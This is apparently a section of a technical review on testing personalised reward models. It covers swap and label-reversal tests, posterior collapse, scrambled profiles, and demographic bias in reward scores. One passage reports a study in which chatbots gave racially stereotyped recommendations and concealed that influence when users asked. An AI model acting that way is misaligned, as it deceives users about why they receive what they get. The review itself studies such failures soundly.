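Suppose a reward model's accuracy rises from 60% to 65% when a developer adds user profiles to its input. The model may be using the profiles to predict what each user wants. But the extra text may instead have made it favour answers that look personal, regardless of the user. Past choices in a profile can also help by serving as examples of good answers. And if the same users appear in training and testing, the model may recognise a profile and repeat the preferences it memorised for that user.

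A swap test helps tell these explanations apart. The experimenter replaces the true user information with false information, keeps the model, the prompt and both answers the same, and checks what changes. The false information can be an empty profile, a scrambled one, another user's profile, or the user's own history with every preference reversed.

Counting changed verdicts is the simplest measure, but it can miss a weak effect. In the earlier 60/40 population, a model with the correct g but only a quarter of the correct h scores the short answer 0.16 below the long one with a majority user's profile, and 1.75 below it with a minority user's. It picks the long answer both times, so it would appear to ignore the profile if we only counted changed verdicts, even though swapping the profile changed the gap by 1.59. Measuring the gap avoids this problem. Neither measure shows whether the change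 was right, unless the experimenter also knows which answer the person in the false profile would prefer.

### Reversing a user's past choices

Wang and colleagues used simulated users, so they knew which answer each user would prefer. They trained scalar reward models with four of a user's past preference pairs in the input. At evaluation, they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some or all of these pairs without changing the prompts or answers. They then worked out which simulated users could have produced the altered history, and kept that history only if all of those users would prefer the answer to the new prompt that the original user would reject. A model that infers preferences from the labels should therefore change its verdict every time.

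The models rarely did. Across three datasets and two underlying language models, only 14.05% of initially correct predictions changed on average.

The models had learned to use the history. On the two-quality test, adding it raised a Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48.4% to 97.1%, and a Llama model's from 49.6% to 99.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models used the content of the history but not the preferences it recorded. They suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before.

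The Qwen model's accuracy of only 53.3% on new prompts with the history in its input supports this reading, because it shows that most of what the model had learned from the histories in training didn't help on those prompts. One possible shortcut is memorisation. The team drew each history from a shared pool of 100 preference pairs, which allows about 3.9 million sets of four. Nearly every training example could therefore have its own set, and a model could learn to associate that set with the right answer without learning anything about preferences. Reversing the labels wouldn't affect this association, because the text stays the same.

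A low flip rate is also to be expected from a model with 53% accuracy. A model that infers the right answer from the labels for 7% of pairs and guesses on the rest is right about 53% of the time, and the labels account for only about one in eight of its correct predictions. The Qwen model's flip rate on the two-quality test was lower still, at 6.8%. The flip rate and the test accuracy are therefore not independent signs of failure. The new information is that training accuracy was so high at the same time.

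Explicit instructions didn't fix the problem. Wang and colleagues added a paragraph, in both training and evaluation, that explained the labels and asked the model to reward answers resembling the chosen ones. On the two-quality test, the Qwen model's flip rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% and its accuracy from 53.3% to 54.0%. On the four-quality test, its flip rate fell from 20.8% to 8.2% and its accuracy from 60.5% to 58.8%.

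P-TTT, the paper's own method, writes each past choice into the network's weights. Reversing the labels on those choices changed 77.81% of its initially correct predictions. The rate is below 100% partly because the reversal affects only the history's contribution to the gap between the two answers' scores. If the shared part of the model favours answer A by 0.5 and the history adds 0.3, the gap is 0.8. With the labels reversed, the gap is 0.2 and A still wins. The reversal of the history's contribution is built into P-TTT's update rule, so the high flip rate confirms that the mechanism works but isn't separate evidence that the model has understood the user. P-TTT's accuracy on new prompts is better evidence of that.

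Wang and colleagues tested only small models, with half a billion and one billion parameters, and size may affect the result. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports an experiment that put examples with flipped labels in language models' prompts. Small models barely changed their predictions, while large ones followed the flipped labels and fell well below 50% accuracy. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes later work in which even hundreds of examples often failed to override smaller models' default predictions. These findings make it risky to assume that a large personalised reward model would fail the reversal test, but they don't show that it would pass, because the experiments used ordinary labels such as "positive" and "negative" and models with no special training on user histories.

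### A user vector that stays the same

A reward model that represents the user as a vector can fail before it scores any answer. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) reversed every past choice of the simulated dog and cat lovers in the Pets test. They gave the reversed choices to VPL's encoder to see whether its distribution over user vectors would change.

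With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average vector for the reversed user was close to the negative of the original, and the spread of the distribution stayed the same. An encoder should behave this way, since the two users have opposite tastes and the evidence about each is equally strong. With an 8-billion-parameter model, neither the average nor the spread changed, so the reward model couldn't distinguish the two users. The larger model's accuracy on Pets was 75.3%, compared with 99.7% for the smaller one.

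Kim and Kim call this posterior collapse, a term also used for the same failure in other models with this kind of encoder. They give two causes. First, compressing varied and noisy choices into one vector is difficult, so the vector is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore it. Second, the reward model can fit many choices from the prompt and answers alone. Once the vector is not useful, the training penalty for moving away from the standard prior favours giving every user the same distribution.

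On the four-quality test, VPL collapsed with both models and at all three penalty settings. None of the vector's numbers varied noticeably between users. Its accuracy was 56.9% to 57.3%, about the same as that of the pooled models (57.1% and 57.4%).

A vector that varies between users doesn't guarantee better predictions. On the two-quality test, at one penalty setting, about 90% of the vector's numbers varied, but VPL scored 62.4% and 62.7% with the two models, compared with 62.3% and 62.6% for the pooled models. A swap test on the encoder alone could have found a difference between users there, even though that difference barely improved accuracy.

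Kim and Kim then used the swap as a training signal. Their method creates an opposite for every user and trains the encoder to give the two users opposite average vectors. It also changes how the vector enters the reward model. On the four-quality test, the method raised accuracy to 61.6% with the smaller model and 62.2% with the larger one. When Wang and colleagues ran it on their own versions of the tests with smaller models, it was at most three points better than a pooled model. A developer who trains an encoder this way has to check it with users' other choices rather than the same swap, because training has already rewarded the encoder for passing the swap test.

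### Scrambled profiles and real users

Written profiles of real people are harder to reverse, because a middle-aged office worker, for example, has no obvious opposite. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong and colleagues scrambled the profiles instead. The benchmark has 1,000 queries from real users of a Chinese chatbot, each with the seven-part profile described earlier. Seven AI assistants answered the queries with and without the user's profile in the prompt. A reward model trained by the team compared the two answers, sometimes with the profile in its own input and sometimes without. It judged each pair in both orders, because reversing the order had changed 9.3% of its verdicts in a pilot study.

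When the reward model was given no profile, it preferred the answer written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons. With the user's true profile, this fell to 54.8%, a shift of 7.7 points towards the personalised answers. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that shift. So about 4.4 points (0.57 × 7.7) depended on having the right profile for the user, and the other 3.3 points appeared even when the profile was wrong.

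Hong and colleagues attribute the shift to the match between user and profile rather than to the presence of profile text. Their figures support this for slightly more than half of the shift. The true share could be higher, since a scrambled profile can still be partly right by chance. Most parts of a profile have only three to five categories, so two users will often match on several parts.

Matching accounted for 66% of the shift among users who often gave both likes and dislikes, but only 34% among those who rarely gave feedback, perhaps because their profiles contain less useful information.

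This experiment doesn't show that users would agree with the new verdicts. The assistant and the reward model are given the same profile, so they could share a mistaken assumption about, say, what well-educated adults like to read. The reward model would then favour the personalised answer because it matched the profile, even if the user disliked it. Length may also have influenced the verdicts. Six of the seven assistants tended to write shorter answers when they had the profile, and the more an assistant shortened its answers, the less often the reward model preferred them.

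On URM-Bench, the set of 800 answer pairs with real users' choices, giving the reward model the true profile raised its accuracy by five points. The entire gain came from the pairs about style and long-term preferences.

Hong and colleagues also falsified the profiles in this benchmark. Using a profile with no meaningful content changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Reversing all seven parts of the profile changed it by 7.26 points overall and by 17.36 points on the style pairs. Changing only the stated expertise changed accuracy by 10.96 points, while changing only the region had almost no effect. The reward model was therefore responding to what the profile contained. The near-zero effect of the empty profile also suggests that the mere presence of profile text doesn't explain the 3.3 points left over in the scrambling experiment, although the two experiments measure different things.

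This is the best evidence so far that a reward model can use a written profile, because it combines a swap test with real choices. But a stricter test of how the model handled technical proficiency, on 258 pairs, found a statistically non-significant change of −2.3 points. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't necessarily interpret every part of the profile in a well-calibrated way.

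### Exchanging fitted parameters

Some designs store each user as a few fitted numbers, so they have no profile text to falsify. An experimenter can instead give one user the numbers fitted to another. Ma and colleagues did this in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* with PAL, VPL, PReF, LoRe and their own small ranker. GPO reads labelled examples instead of storing numbers, so they swapped the examples between users.

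The task was to explain why a product or place suits a particular user. Each method picked one of 64 candidate explanations and was scored on how much that explanation overlapped with what the user had written (ROUGE-L, from 0 to 1). The methods that needed labelled choices learned about each user from up to eight past interactions.

Swapping the user information changed the average score by at most 0.0008. By comparison, picking with the team's ranker instead of taking a single random candidate raised the score on the Amazon data by about 0.07, so information specific to the user accounted for at most roughly 1% of that improvement. The methods had learned something useful about which candidates to pick, but almost all of it was the same for every user.

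Ma and colleagues explain this by noting that the candidates were already personalised, because the language model had the user's profile in its prompt when it wrote all 64 of them. Judging which candidate came closest to what the user would write then apparently depended little on further information about the user. If every candidate already mentions a user's love of quiet cafés, for example, knowing about it doesn't help to choose between them.

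This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Eight past interactions may be too few to fit useful parameters, or overlap may be too crude a measure to capture the differences users care about. Repeating the swap of users' parameters on candidates written without the profile would help test the explanation. If it is right, using another user's parameters should then noticeably worsen the results.

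The result is also an average over many choices. Exchanging the personal parameters could change which candidate a method picks for many users without changing the average score, if the new picks were about as good as the old ones. The experiment therefore shows that the personal parameters were nearly useless for this task, but they may still have influenced individual choices.

### Why another user's history can mislead the experimenter

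If accuracy drops sharply when a user's information is swapped for someone else's, the model seems to have relied on the right person's information. Several studies reason this way. *APeB* (2026) tested whether models could pick the product a user had bought over close alternatives. The models received the user's own history, a history of equal length from someone else, or no history. The paper attributes useful performance to the user's own history rather than to extra text in general. In *PRIME* (2025), performance also fell sharply when the researchers replaced a user's profile and personal model weights with those of other users.

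But another user's history is usually about different topics. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters when sorting news articles into 15 categories, with six items from the user's history as a guide. A language model with fixed weights received the history through a small trained component. The table shows accuracy with different histories.

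| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Assembled from other users' articles, with matching categories and similar text | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered performance by 10.1 points, but the user's own history raised it by only 2.3 points compared with a model that had never had one. The other 7.9 points of the drop are harm done by the wrong history. A model that relies on its input will do badly when the input is misleading, so the drop is a poor measure of how much the right history helped.

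Most of the penalty also came from the topics in the history, not from anything more personal. When Romanova and colleagues replaced the articles with only their category labels, the gap between the user's own history and a random user's was still 8.7 points, or 86% of the original. With the assembled histories, which match the user's categories, the penalty shrank to 0.9 points.

Models may also have memorised users in the study's real data, as they may have done in the label-reversal experiment. The team trained some models with a similar user's history permanently assigned to each user. These models scored 78.9%, almost as well as models trained on the right histories, but fell to 76.1% when given the users' own histories. They may have used the wrong history to recognise each user, though they could also have learned from the topics in it. For users who had appeared in training, accuracy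 was 3.2 points higher with their own history than with a similar user's. For new users the advantage was 0.65 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

The exact proportions won't carry over to reward models, because news categories aren't preferences and topic is a legitimate clue to a category. But swapping histories creates the same problem for reward models. If a user who asks about gardening is given a software engineer's history in place of their own, the model's verdicts may get worse because the history is irrelevant to the question, whether or not the model had learned anything about the gardener's taste in answers.

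A fairer replacement differs from the original only in which user it came from. *Less Is Personal* (2026) replaces one record at a time with another user's record of similar meaning, length and relevance to the question, and counts only the original's remaining advantage over the replacement as personal. This may be too strict for some purposes, because people with similar histories may also have similar tastes, and a model would get no credit for learning those shared tastes.

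### Which failures each test can detect

The table shows what should happen to a reward model's verdicts, depending on what the model does with user information. These predictions assume that the answers differ in ways that matter to the users, which may not have been true of the 64 personalised candidates.

| What the model does | Profile removed | Another user's profile | Preferences in the history reversed | Accuracy for new users |
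|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the information | No change | No change | No change | Same as without it |
| Reacts to any profile | Change | No change | No change | Rises only if personal-looking answers are better |
| Recognises users it has memorised | Change for known users | Change for known users | Little change if the text stays the same | Little or no gain |
| Uses the content wrongly | Change | Change | Change | Falls, or doesn't rise |
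| Uses the content correctly | Change | Change towards the other user's choice | Change towards the opposite choice | Rises |

Removing the profile can expose a model that ignores it, such as the collapsed versions of VPL, but can't distinguish between the other cases. Substituting another user's profile identifies models that react to any profile. Reversing the labels is better at exposing memorisation because it leaves the text in place.

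An experiment could test whether a reward model uses profiles correctly by finding two people who disagreed about the same pair of answers. The model would score the pair twice, once with each person's profile. A model that ignores the profiles, or reacts to both in the same way, gets exactly one verdict right. A model that uses them correctly gets both right, and one that confuses the two people gets both wrong. If neither person appeared in training, an average above 50% can only come from what the profiles contain. The pineapple-pizza pairs used this design with written criteria. Ordinary chat logs can't provide such pairs for real users, because each user asks different questions and sees different answers.

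## Does a profile distort the score instead of informing it?

Holding one answer fixed and changing only the description of the user is easier than finding two people who disagree about the same pair of answers. Any change in the score must then come from the description. This test can expose a reward model that scores advice lower when an anxious person asks for it, or higher when a man does. But a changed score isn't necessarily distorted, because a personalised reward model should sometimes score the same answer differently for different people.

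### One answer, six psychological profiles

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with psychological profiles. They built a dataset called Chameleon from Reddit posts and had GPT-4o infer the personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk that each post expressed. They then sorted the posts into six clusters, each treated as a type of user. The "distressed" user, for example, is anxious and has little confidence, while the "driven" user is emotionally stable and focused on achievement.

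The test used 127 questions, of which 77 were survey questions about politics and society and 50 were everyday dilemmas, such as whether to lend money to relatives who may not pay it back. GPT-4o answered each question once, without a profile. Three reward models then each scored that answer seven times, once with no profile and once with each of the six profiles placed before the question. The table shows how far each profile moved the average score, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

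| Profile | ArmoRM | DeBERTa | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | +0.76 | −1.08 | −1.12 |
| Self-actualised | +0.77 | −0.91 | −1.09 |
| Nonconformist | +0.71 | −0.89 | −1.07 |
| Risk-seeking | +0.61 | −1.16 | −1.12 |
| Supportive | +0.58 | −0.90 | −1.02 |
| Driven | +0.31 | −1.11 | −1.02 |

Every profile raised ArmoRM's scores and lowered the other two models' scores. Harry and colleagues conclude that reward models react to user labels in arbitrary ways. They warn that a policy trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise vulnerable users, while one trained with Skywork would learn to neglect them.

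The models disagree, but there is little sign that they disagree about vulnerability. Skywork's scores fell almost as much for the driven user as for the distressed user, although the two profiles are nearly opposites. DeBERTa's fell slightly more for the driven user. The simplest explanation is that adding any profile lowered both models' scores, since each profile was a long card of ratings and advice on tone that looks nothing like an ordinary prompt. A card of the same length with no psychological content would have tested this explanation, but the experiment didn't include one.

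ArmoRM's scores did vary by profile, rising by 0.31 for the driven user and by 0.58 to 0.77 for the others. The largest rise was for the self-actualised user, who is secure and independent, so the larger rises don't seem to be specific to vulnerable people.

Language models that write answers can show a similar pattern. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of revealing a user's race, including names, earlier dialogue and explicit descriptions. The form of the cue mattered more than the group it indicated. The same type of cue changed the answers almost identically for Black and white users (a correlation of about 0.98), while different types of cue for the same group produced changes that correlated at only about 0.66.

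The warning about training also assumes that the profiles changed which answer would score highest. Harry and colleagues scored only one answer per question, so the whole shift could be in b, the part of the score that is the same for every answer and has no effect on what the policy learns. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem when they scrambled their profiles, because their reward model compared two answers each time.

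Differences between the seven conditions accounted for 22% to 60% of the variation in scores on the dilemmas, depending on the model, and 3% to 23% on the survey questions. Harry and colleagues had written the dilemmas so that the right answer depends on the user's psychology, so the models may have made more use of the profile where it mattered. But these percentages also rise when scores vary less from one question to the next, so the profiles could have shifted scores by the same amount in both sets.

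### Should a generic answer get the same score from everyone?

Harry and colleagues count any difference between profiles as an error. Their rule is that for any two user descriptions u and u′,

r(x, y | u) = r(x, y | u′)

They compare this to judging a teacher, who shouldn't get a lower grade for having a struggling student. However, they also want a policy to adapt, for example by reassuring an anxious user and giving a confident one practical steps. A reward model that followed their rule for every answer couldn't train a policy to do this because, like any pooled reward model, it would rank the reassuring answer and the practical answer the same way for both users. To score how well a policy adapts, a reward model needs information about the user.

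GPT-4o also wrote the experiment's answers without a profile, so they were generic. A brisk answer about lending money to relatives may well be worse for someone who is anxious and easily overwhelmed, and a lower score would then be correct. This could explain why Skywork's and DeBERTa's scores fell for the distressed user, but not why they fell just as far for the driven user, whom a brisk answer should suit.

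Scoring both a reassuring answer and a practical one would help distinguish these possibilities. If the reward model uses the profiles sensibly, the reassuring answer should score higher than the practical one for the distressed user and lower for the driven user.

### How much of a psychological profile is stable?

A profile can also distort a reward model's score if it describes how someone felt last month. Chameleon contains 5,001 posts by 1,667 people, three per person, each from a different Reddit forum. Harry and colleagues attribute about 74% of the variation in the inferred profiles to differences between posts by the same person, which they interpret as the person's state at the time, and 26% to stable differences between people.

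These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because three posts per person give very noisy averages. Suppose the profiles were pure noise with a variance of 1. The average of three posts would still have a variance of 1/3, so people would seem to differ from each other. Dividing this by the total would give a stable share of

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25%

although no stable differences exist. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that their variance between people includes this kind of sampling error, and their estimates for the 26 psychological scales run from 25% to 31%. If they made no correction for it, an estimate of 27% would correspond to a true stable share of about 4%, and the rest would be an unknown mixture of changing states and noise.

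They argue that noise can't explain the result, because the estimates are so similar for 26 different scales, but noise would also give about 25% on every scale. The clusters also look close to random. All three posts were in the same cluster for 5.3% of people and in three different clusters for 50.7%, compared with 2.8% and 55.6% if posts fell at random into six equally common clusters.

The inferred profiles may be noisy because GPT-4o filled in psychological questionnaires on each person's behalf using only features of a single post. The team extracted these features in two ways, and the resulting scores for the same scale had an average correlation of only 0.06. Whole profiles had an average correlation of 0.71, but nearly everyone scores higher on kindness than on gambling, so profiles of two different people might also correlate quite well.

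The profiles do contain some information. For instance, posts in a personal finance forum expressed more concern with security and achievement, as the team had predicted. Earlier psychological research that Harry and colleagues cite puts the stable share of personality in everyday behaviour at only 20% to 40%. It is therefore reasonable to believe people's needs vary a good deal with the situation, but the 74% figure doesn't measure how much. A reward model that treats "anxious", inferred from one post, as a permanent fact about the user will probably misjudge many later conversations.

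### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

Profiles often contain demographic facts, and a reward model may already associate these with particular opinions or behaviour. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked for such associations in seven open reward models. One part of the study used 493 questions from US opinion surveys, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Elle had each model score every answer option and converted the scores into percentages, giving each option a share proportional to the exponential of its score. The measure of agreement with a group was

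1 − (distance between the two sets of percentages) / (largest possible distance)

On similar questions built from PRISM, the models' agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for a model based on Pythia. But the models largely matched the same groups best, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings of the groups on the US surveys. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and did worse with some religious groups and with people at the political extremes.

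A reward model can do well on this measure by scoring all the options equally. Suppose a group splits 60/40 on a question with two options. A model that gives both options the same score produces a 50/50 split, for an agreement of 0.90. A model that scores the majority's option 3 points higher produces a 95/5 split, for an agreement of only 0.65, although it ranks the options as most of the group would. A model that scores options equally would also agree more with an evenly divided group than with a united one. This could explain some of the consistency in the rankings, so they are uncertain evidence of which group's preferences a reward model would favor.

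Elle also tested the models for stereotypes. In one set of questions, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of an explosion, and the model scores three answers to "who planted the bomb?" Without further information, the right answer is "unknown". Beaver and a DeBERTa model tended to score the stereotyped answer highest, while two Pythia models tended to score "unknown" highest. UltraRM did well on this test, but on a test of sentence continuations about a person, it scored the stereotyped ones higher for every demographic group.

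These questions are about third parties, so they don't show how a model would treat a user from the same group. Elle's steering experiment comes closer, because it told five to seven of the models, depending on the test, to take a particular group's view. The prompt gave a short biography, asked the model to answer as a member of the group, or included a survey question about the trait with its answer filled in. The effect sizes were 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, all statistically significant but small, and most models matched the target group better without the prompt. On the sentence test, the demographic prompts made two of the five models favour stereotypes more often and one less often, and the other two barely changed.

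A correct response to such a prompt might also be small, because knowing that someone is a woman reveals little about her view on most survey questions. More worryingly, the distribution of opinions tended to move in the wrong direction. The models had some ability to use context, since Pitis and colleagues found that UltraRM followed an explicit criterion in 88% of their pairs. But a demographic label requires the model to infer what the person thinks, and these models, mostly tested in 2024, did this poorly.

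### Race and gender cues with identical answers

The effect of an identity cue depends on whether it describes the person who wrote the answer or the person who asked. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements such as "I am a woman" to the beginning of answers. A Llama 2 reward model trained on Reddit's legal advice forum preferred an answer with this statement to the same answer without it in 98.8% of cases. That figure exaggerates the effect, because the two versions are otherwise identical, so even a tiny preference would decide nearly every comparison. Accuracy is a more informative measure, and it fell from 79% to about 61% when the team added the statement only to the worse answer in each pair.

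The direction of the preference depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit comments favoured "woman" over "man" and "black" over "white". Those trained on a dataset of chatbot answers favoured answers with no statement, and "white" over "black". The underlying language models started with different preferences, but training on the same data made those preferences similar, so the preference data seem to be their main source.

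*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found a related problem in reward models for images. Their scores varied with the race and gender of the person shown, often in line with the demographics of real occupations. Some of the compared images also differed in details such as earrings or facial hair. In both studies the cue is part of the answer, so it directly affects which answer scores higher.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, put the cue in the prompt instead. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in one word or phrase for race (Black or white) or gender (female or male), and that they thought should get the same answer. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) scored every answer under both prompts. The team kept only answers that contained none of the racial or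 gendered words on their swap list, so that the text was identical both times.

| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage of the white or male prompt | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Share of answers scored higher under that prompt | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Advantage for answers written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Advantage for answers written for the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

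The same answer usually scored higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. The last two rows show that this advantage combines a shift common to both sets of answers with a bonus that an answer gets under the prompt it was written for. For race, the shift is 0.24 (the average of 0.331 and 0.153) and the bonus is 0.09 (half the difference between them). For gender, the shift is 0.23 and the bonus is 0.15.

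Demir and colleagues point out that the common shift has no effect in GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. The bonus does have an effect, because it can change which answer scores higher. If an answer written for the male prompt and one written for the female prompt have equal average scores over the two prompts, the first leads by 0.15 under the male prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that lead into a 54% chance of being preferred. Under the female prompt, that answer's chance is 46%. For race, the figures are 52% and 48%.

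These differences are small for a single choice, but reinforcement learning makes many small updates in whatever direction raises the score. Demir and colleagues found that ordinary training with this reward model made a policy's answers to the two groups diverge.

It isn't clear what the bonus rewards. The swap list covers only gendered words and "black" and "white", so an answer could still mention an organisation for African Americans and count as neutral. In some prompts the cue describes someone other than the user, such as a ten-year-old boy visiting Disneyland. The experiment therefore measures sensitivity to demographic words in the prompt, and only partly sensitivity to who is asking.

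The bonus is also what a developer of a personalised reward model would hope to find, because an answer written for a particular person should score higher with that person's profile than with someone else's. Its sign and size therefore can't show whether the reward model is responding to a need or to a stereotype.

### When should a score depend on the user?

Safety is the clearest reason to let scores vary. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without a profile. Answers that averaged about 5 ("safe") without a profile averaged about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly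 vulnerable clients and 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability.

Only some profiles lowered this judge's ratings, so it wasn't just reacting to the presence of a profile. But its instructions were to consider the likelihood and severity of harm to the person described, so lower ratings for vulnerable people were to be expected, and no experts checked whether the size of the drop was right. Including up to five facts about the client in the question raised the ratings of answers for highly vulnerable clients to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile.

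Unlike an ordinary preference score, a safety rating has a meaningful absolute level. If every available answer is dangerous for someone with heavy debts, a safety judge should rate them all low so that the system can refuse or refer the person elsewhere. A shift common to all answers is then useful information. Bradley-Terry training never sets this absolute level, so a developer who applied a safety threshold to Skywork's scores would have good reason to worry about the shifts that Harry and colleagues found.

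For many requests, however, identity should make no difference. Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect of their identity statements by adding random ones to the training answers and leaving the preference labels unchanged. This made the reward model much more robust, with almost no loss of accuracy, but it also assumes that the statements never matter. If a developer added random profiles to the prompts in the same way, the reward model would learn to ignore profiles altogether.

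Demir and colleagues try to draw the line request by request. They sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts into three classes:

- **Invariant** (67%): both people should get the same advice, in the same depth and tone, as with cooking instructions.
- **Dependent** (15%): a correct answer needs the information, because it changes a health risk, for example, or because the user asked for notable female filmmakers.
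- **Agnostic** (18%): a tailored answer and a neutral one are both acceptable, as with advice before a blind date.

A language model assigned the classes, following a policy that the team developed with experts. Demir and colleagues accept that the policy contains contestable judgements. They decided not to release their evaluation rubrics or dataset splits because they did not want to present them as the truth about when identity matters.

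With such classes, researchers can check for both kinds of error. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) proposes two measures for language models. Difference awareness is the share of questions requiring different treatment on which the model correctly treats groups differently. Contextual awareness is the share of cases where the model treats groups differently in which it is correct to do so. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions that require different treatment and 1,000 that don't. A model that never distinguishes between groups gets 0 for difference awareness. A model that always does so, and is right whenever a difference is called for, gets 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. A swap test that counts every change as bias would rank the first model higher, while one that counts every change as personalisation would rank the second higher.

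### Stated needs and stereotypes

A stated need is much better grounds for changing a score than group membership. Suppose 60% of older users prefer a simplified explanation. A reward model given only a user's age is most accurate when it favours the simplified answer for all of them. Its pairwise accuracy is then 60%, which is better than guessing, but it is always wrong about the other 40%. If one of these users has written "I'm a retired engineer and I want the technical detail", the model should score the technical answer higher.

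Higher average accuracy can therefore hide stereotyping. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), seven language models were given demographic profiles. The profiles improved the average match with people's values for five of the models, but did so by making responses for people with similar demographics more alike. The paper recommends building a record of each person's interactions instead of using demographic labels. Demographic information can also lower accuracy, as it did in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) when used to predict which answers people would choose.

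Users may not know that a label has influenced what they get. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their race or revealed it indirectly, and that the chatbots' replies concealed this influence when users asked about it. They argue that a chatbot should tell users when their identity has affected a recommendation. A scalar reward model outputs a score without an explanation, so a developer would have to find such influences by testing.

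One test would vary the user's stated need separately from their race or gender. If only race or gender changes, the gap between the reward model's scores for two answers should stay the same, unless the request makes race or gender relevant. A model that fails this part is stereotyping. If only the stated need changes, the gap should change, and a model whose gap stays the same isn't using what the user said.

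Some cases remain difficult because the user mentions a group without saying why. In one of Demir and colleagues' examples, a person writes that they are Black and asks how to reach a long-term savings goal, and the team treats race as irrelevant. A policy from one of their training runs recommended Black-led financial institutions and churches, and added that Black people who save regularly reach their goals 70% faster. The statistic helps nobody, but some people who mention their race in such a question may want the recommendations. Researchers could find out how many by asking people who write such prompts to choose between an answer with the recommendations and one without. Even if most chose the recommendations, a developer might leave them out to avoid giving the others advice based on an assumption they resent.

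## Does a reward model fitted to one person beat one fitted to everybody?

A reward model fitted to one person can capture that person's tastes, but it has only that person's choices to learn from. A pooled reward model learns from everyone's choices, but it has to rank answers the same way for every user. Most methods look for a compromise between the two. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses a standard statistical formula for this, in which the estimate for one user gets the weight

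ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

and the population average gets the rest. Here τ² is the variance of the true differences between people, and V is the error variance of the estimate for this user.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much a user values brevity. If the variance between people (τ²) is 1 and the estimate from the user's own 20 choices has an error variance (V) of 3, that estimate gets a weight of 25%. With 200 choices, V falls to about 0.3 and the weight rises to 77%. If people hardly differ and τ² is 0.1, the weights are only 3% with 20 choices and 25% with 200. Fitting a model to each person therefore helps when people disagree strongly or supply many choices. Research datasets vary widely in both.

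### How much do the test users disagree?

The most extreme disagreements come from simulated users. One example is the two-quality test, UF-P-2. Wang and colleagues' pooled model scored about 50% on their version, which suggests that users who value helpfulness and users who value honesty want opposite answers on nearly every pair. Users seem to disagree less in the versions used by Nam and colleagues and by Kim and Kim, where pooled models scored 58% to about 62%.

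Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, simulate users by mixing existing reward models. They collected eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts from leading language models of the time and scored every answer with ten reward models. A simulated user i is a set of ten weights, and the user's score for an answer is

Rᵢ(x, y) = w₁RM₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀RM₁₀(x, y)

In a population of 1,000 such users, the most popular answer had a majority for only about half of the prompts. When a reward model judged on behalf of 1,000 written personas instead, the most popular answer had a majority for close to 90% of them. The simulated users also disagreed more about prompts containing words like "imagine" or "poem" than about questions starting with "who" or "when", as one would hope.

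But these simulated users' tastes exactly follow the low-rank formula behind LoRe and PReF, with K = 10, and real people's tastes may not. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users closely resemble people, but they report that the users' answers to opinion surveys match the US public's better than several language models' answers do. This is weak evidence of realism, because ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored within 0.03 of the simulated users (on a scale up to 1) for four demographic groups.

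PRISM has real users, but each wrote their own prompts, so hardly any two people judged the same pair of answers and nobody can count how often they disagree. Some choices also have little to do with taste. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked who the South African president was. One answer named Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this might have changed. The user preferred the second answer, as most people would. The filter that Ryan and colleagues applied to PRISM should remove many such cases, though people may still agree where language-model judges don't.

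PRISM users do differ in how they use the rating scale, but those differences don't affect which answer a user prefers. Raj fitted a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 users to convert a pooled model's scores into that user's ratings from 0 to 100. The typical error in predicting a rating fell from 25.5 points to 23.3, but pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.3%, because adding an offset or multiplying by a positive slope doesn't change which of two answers scores higher.

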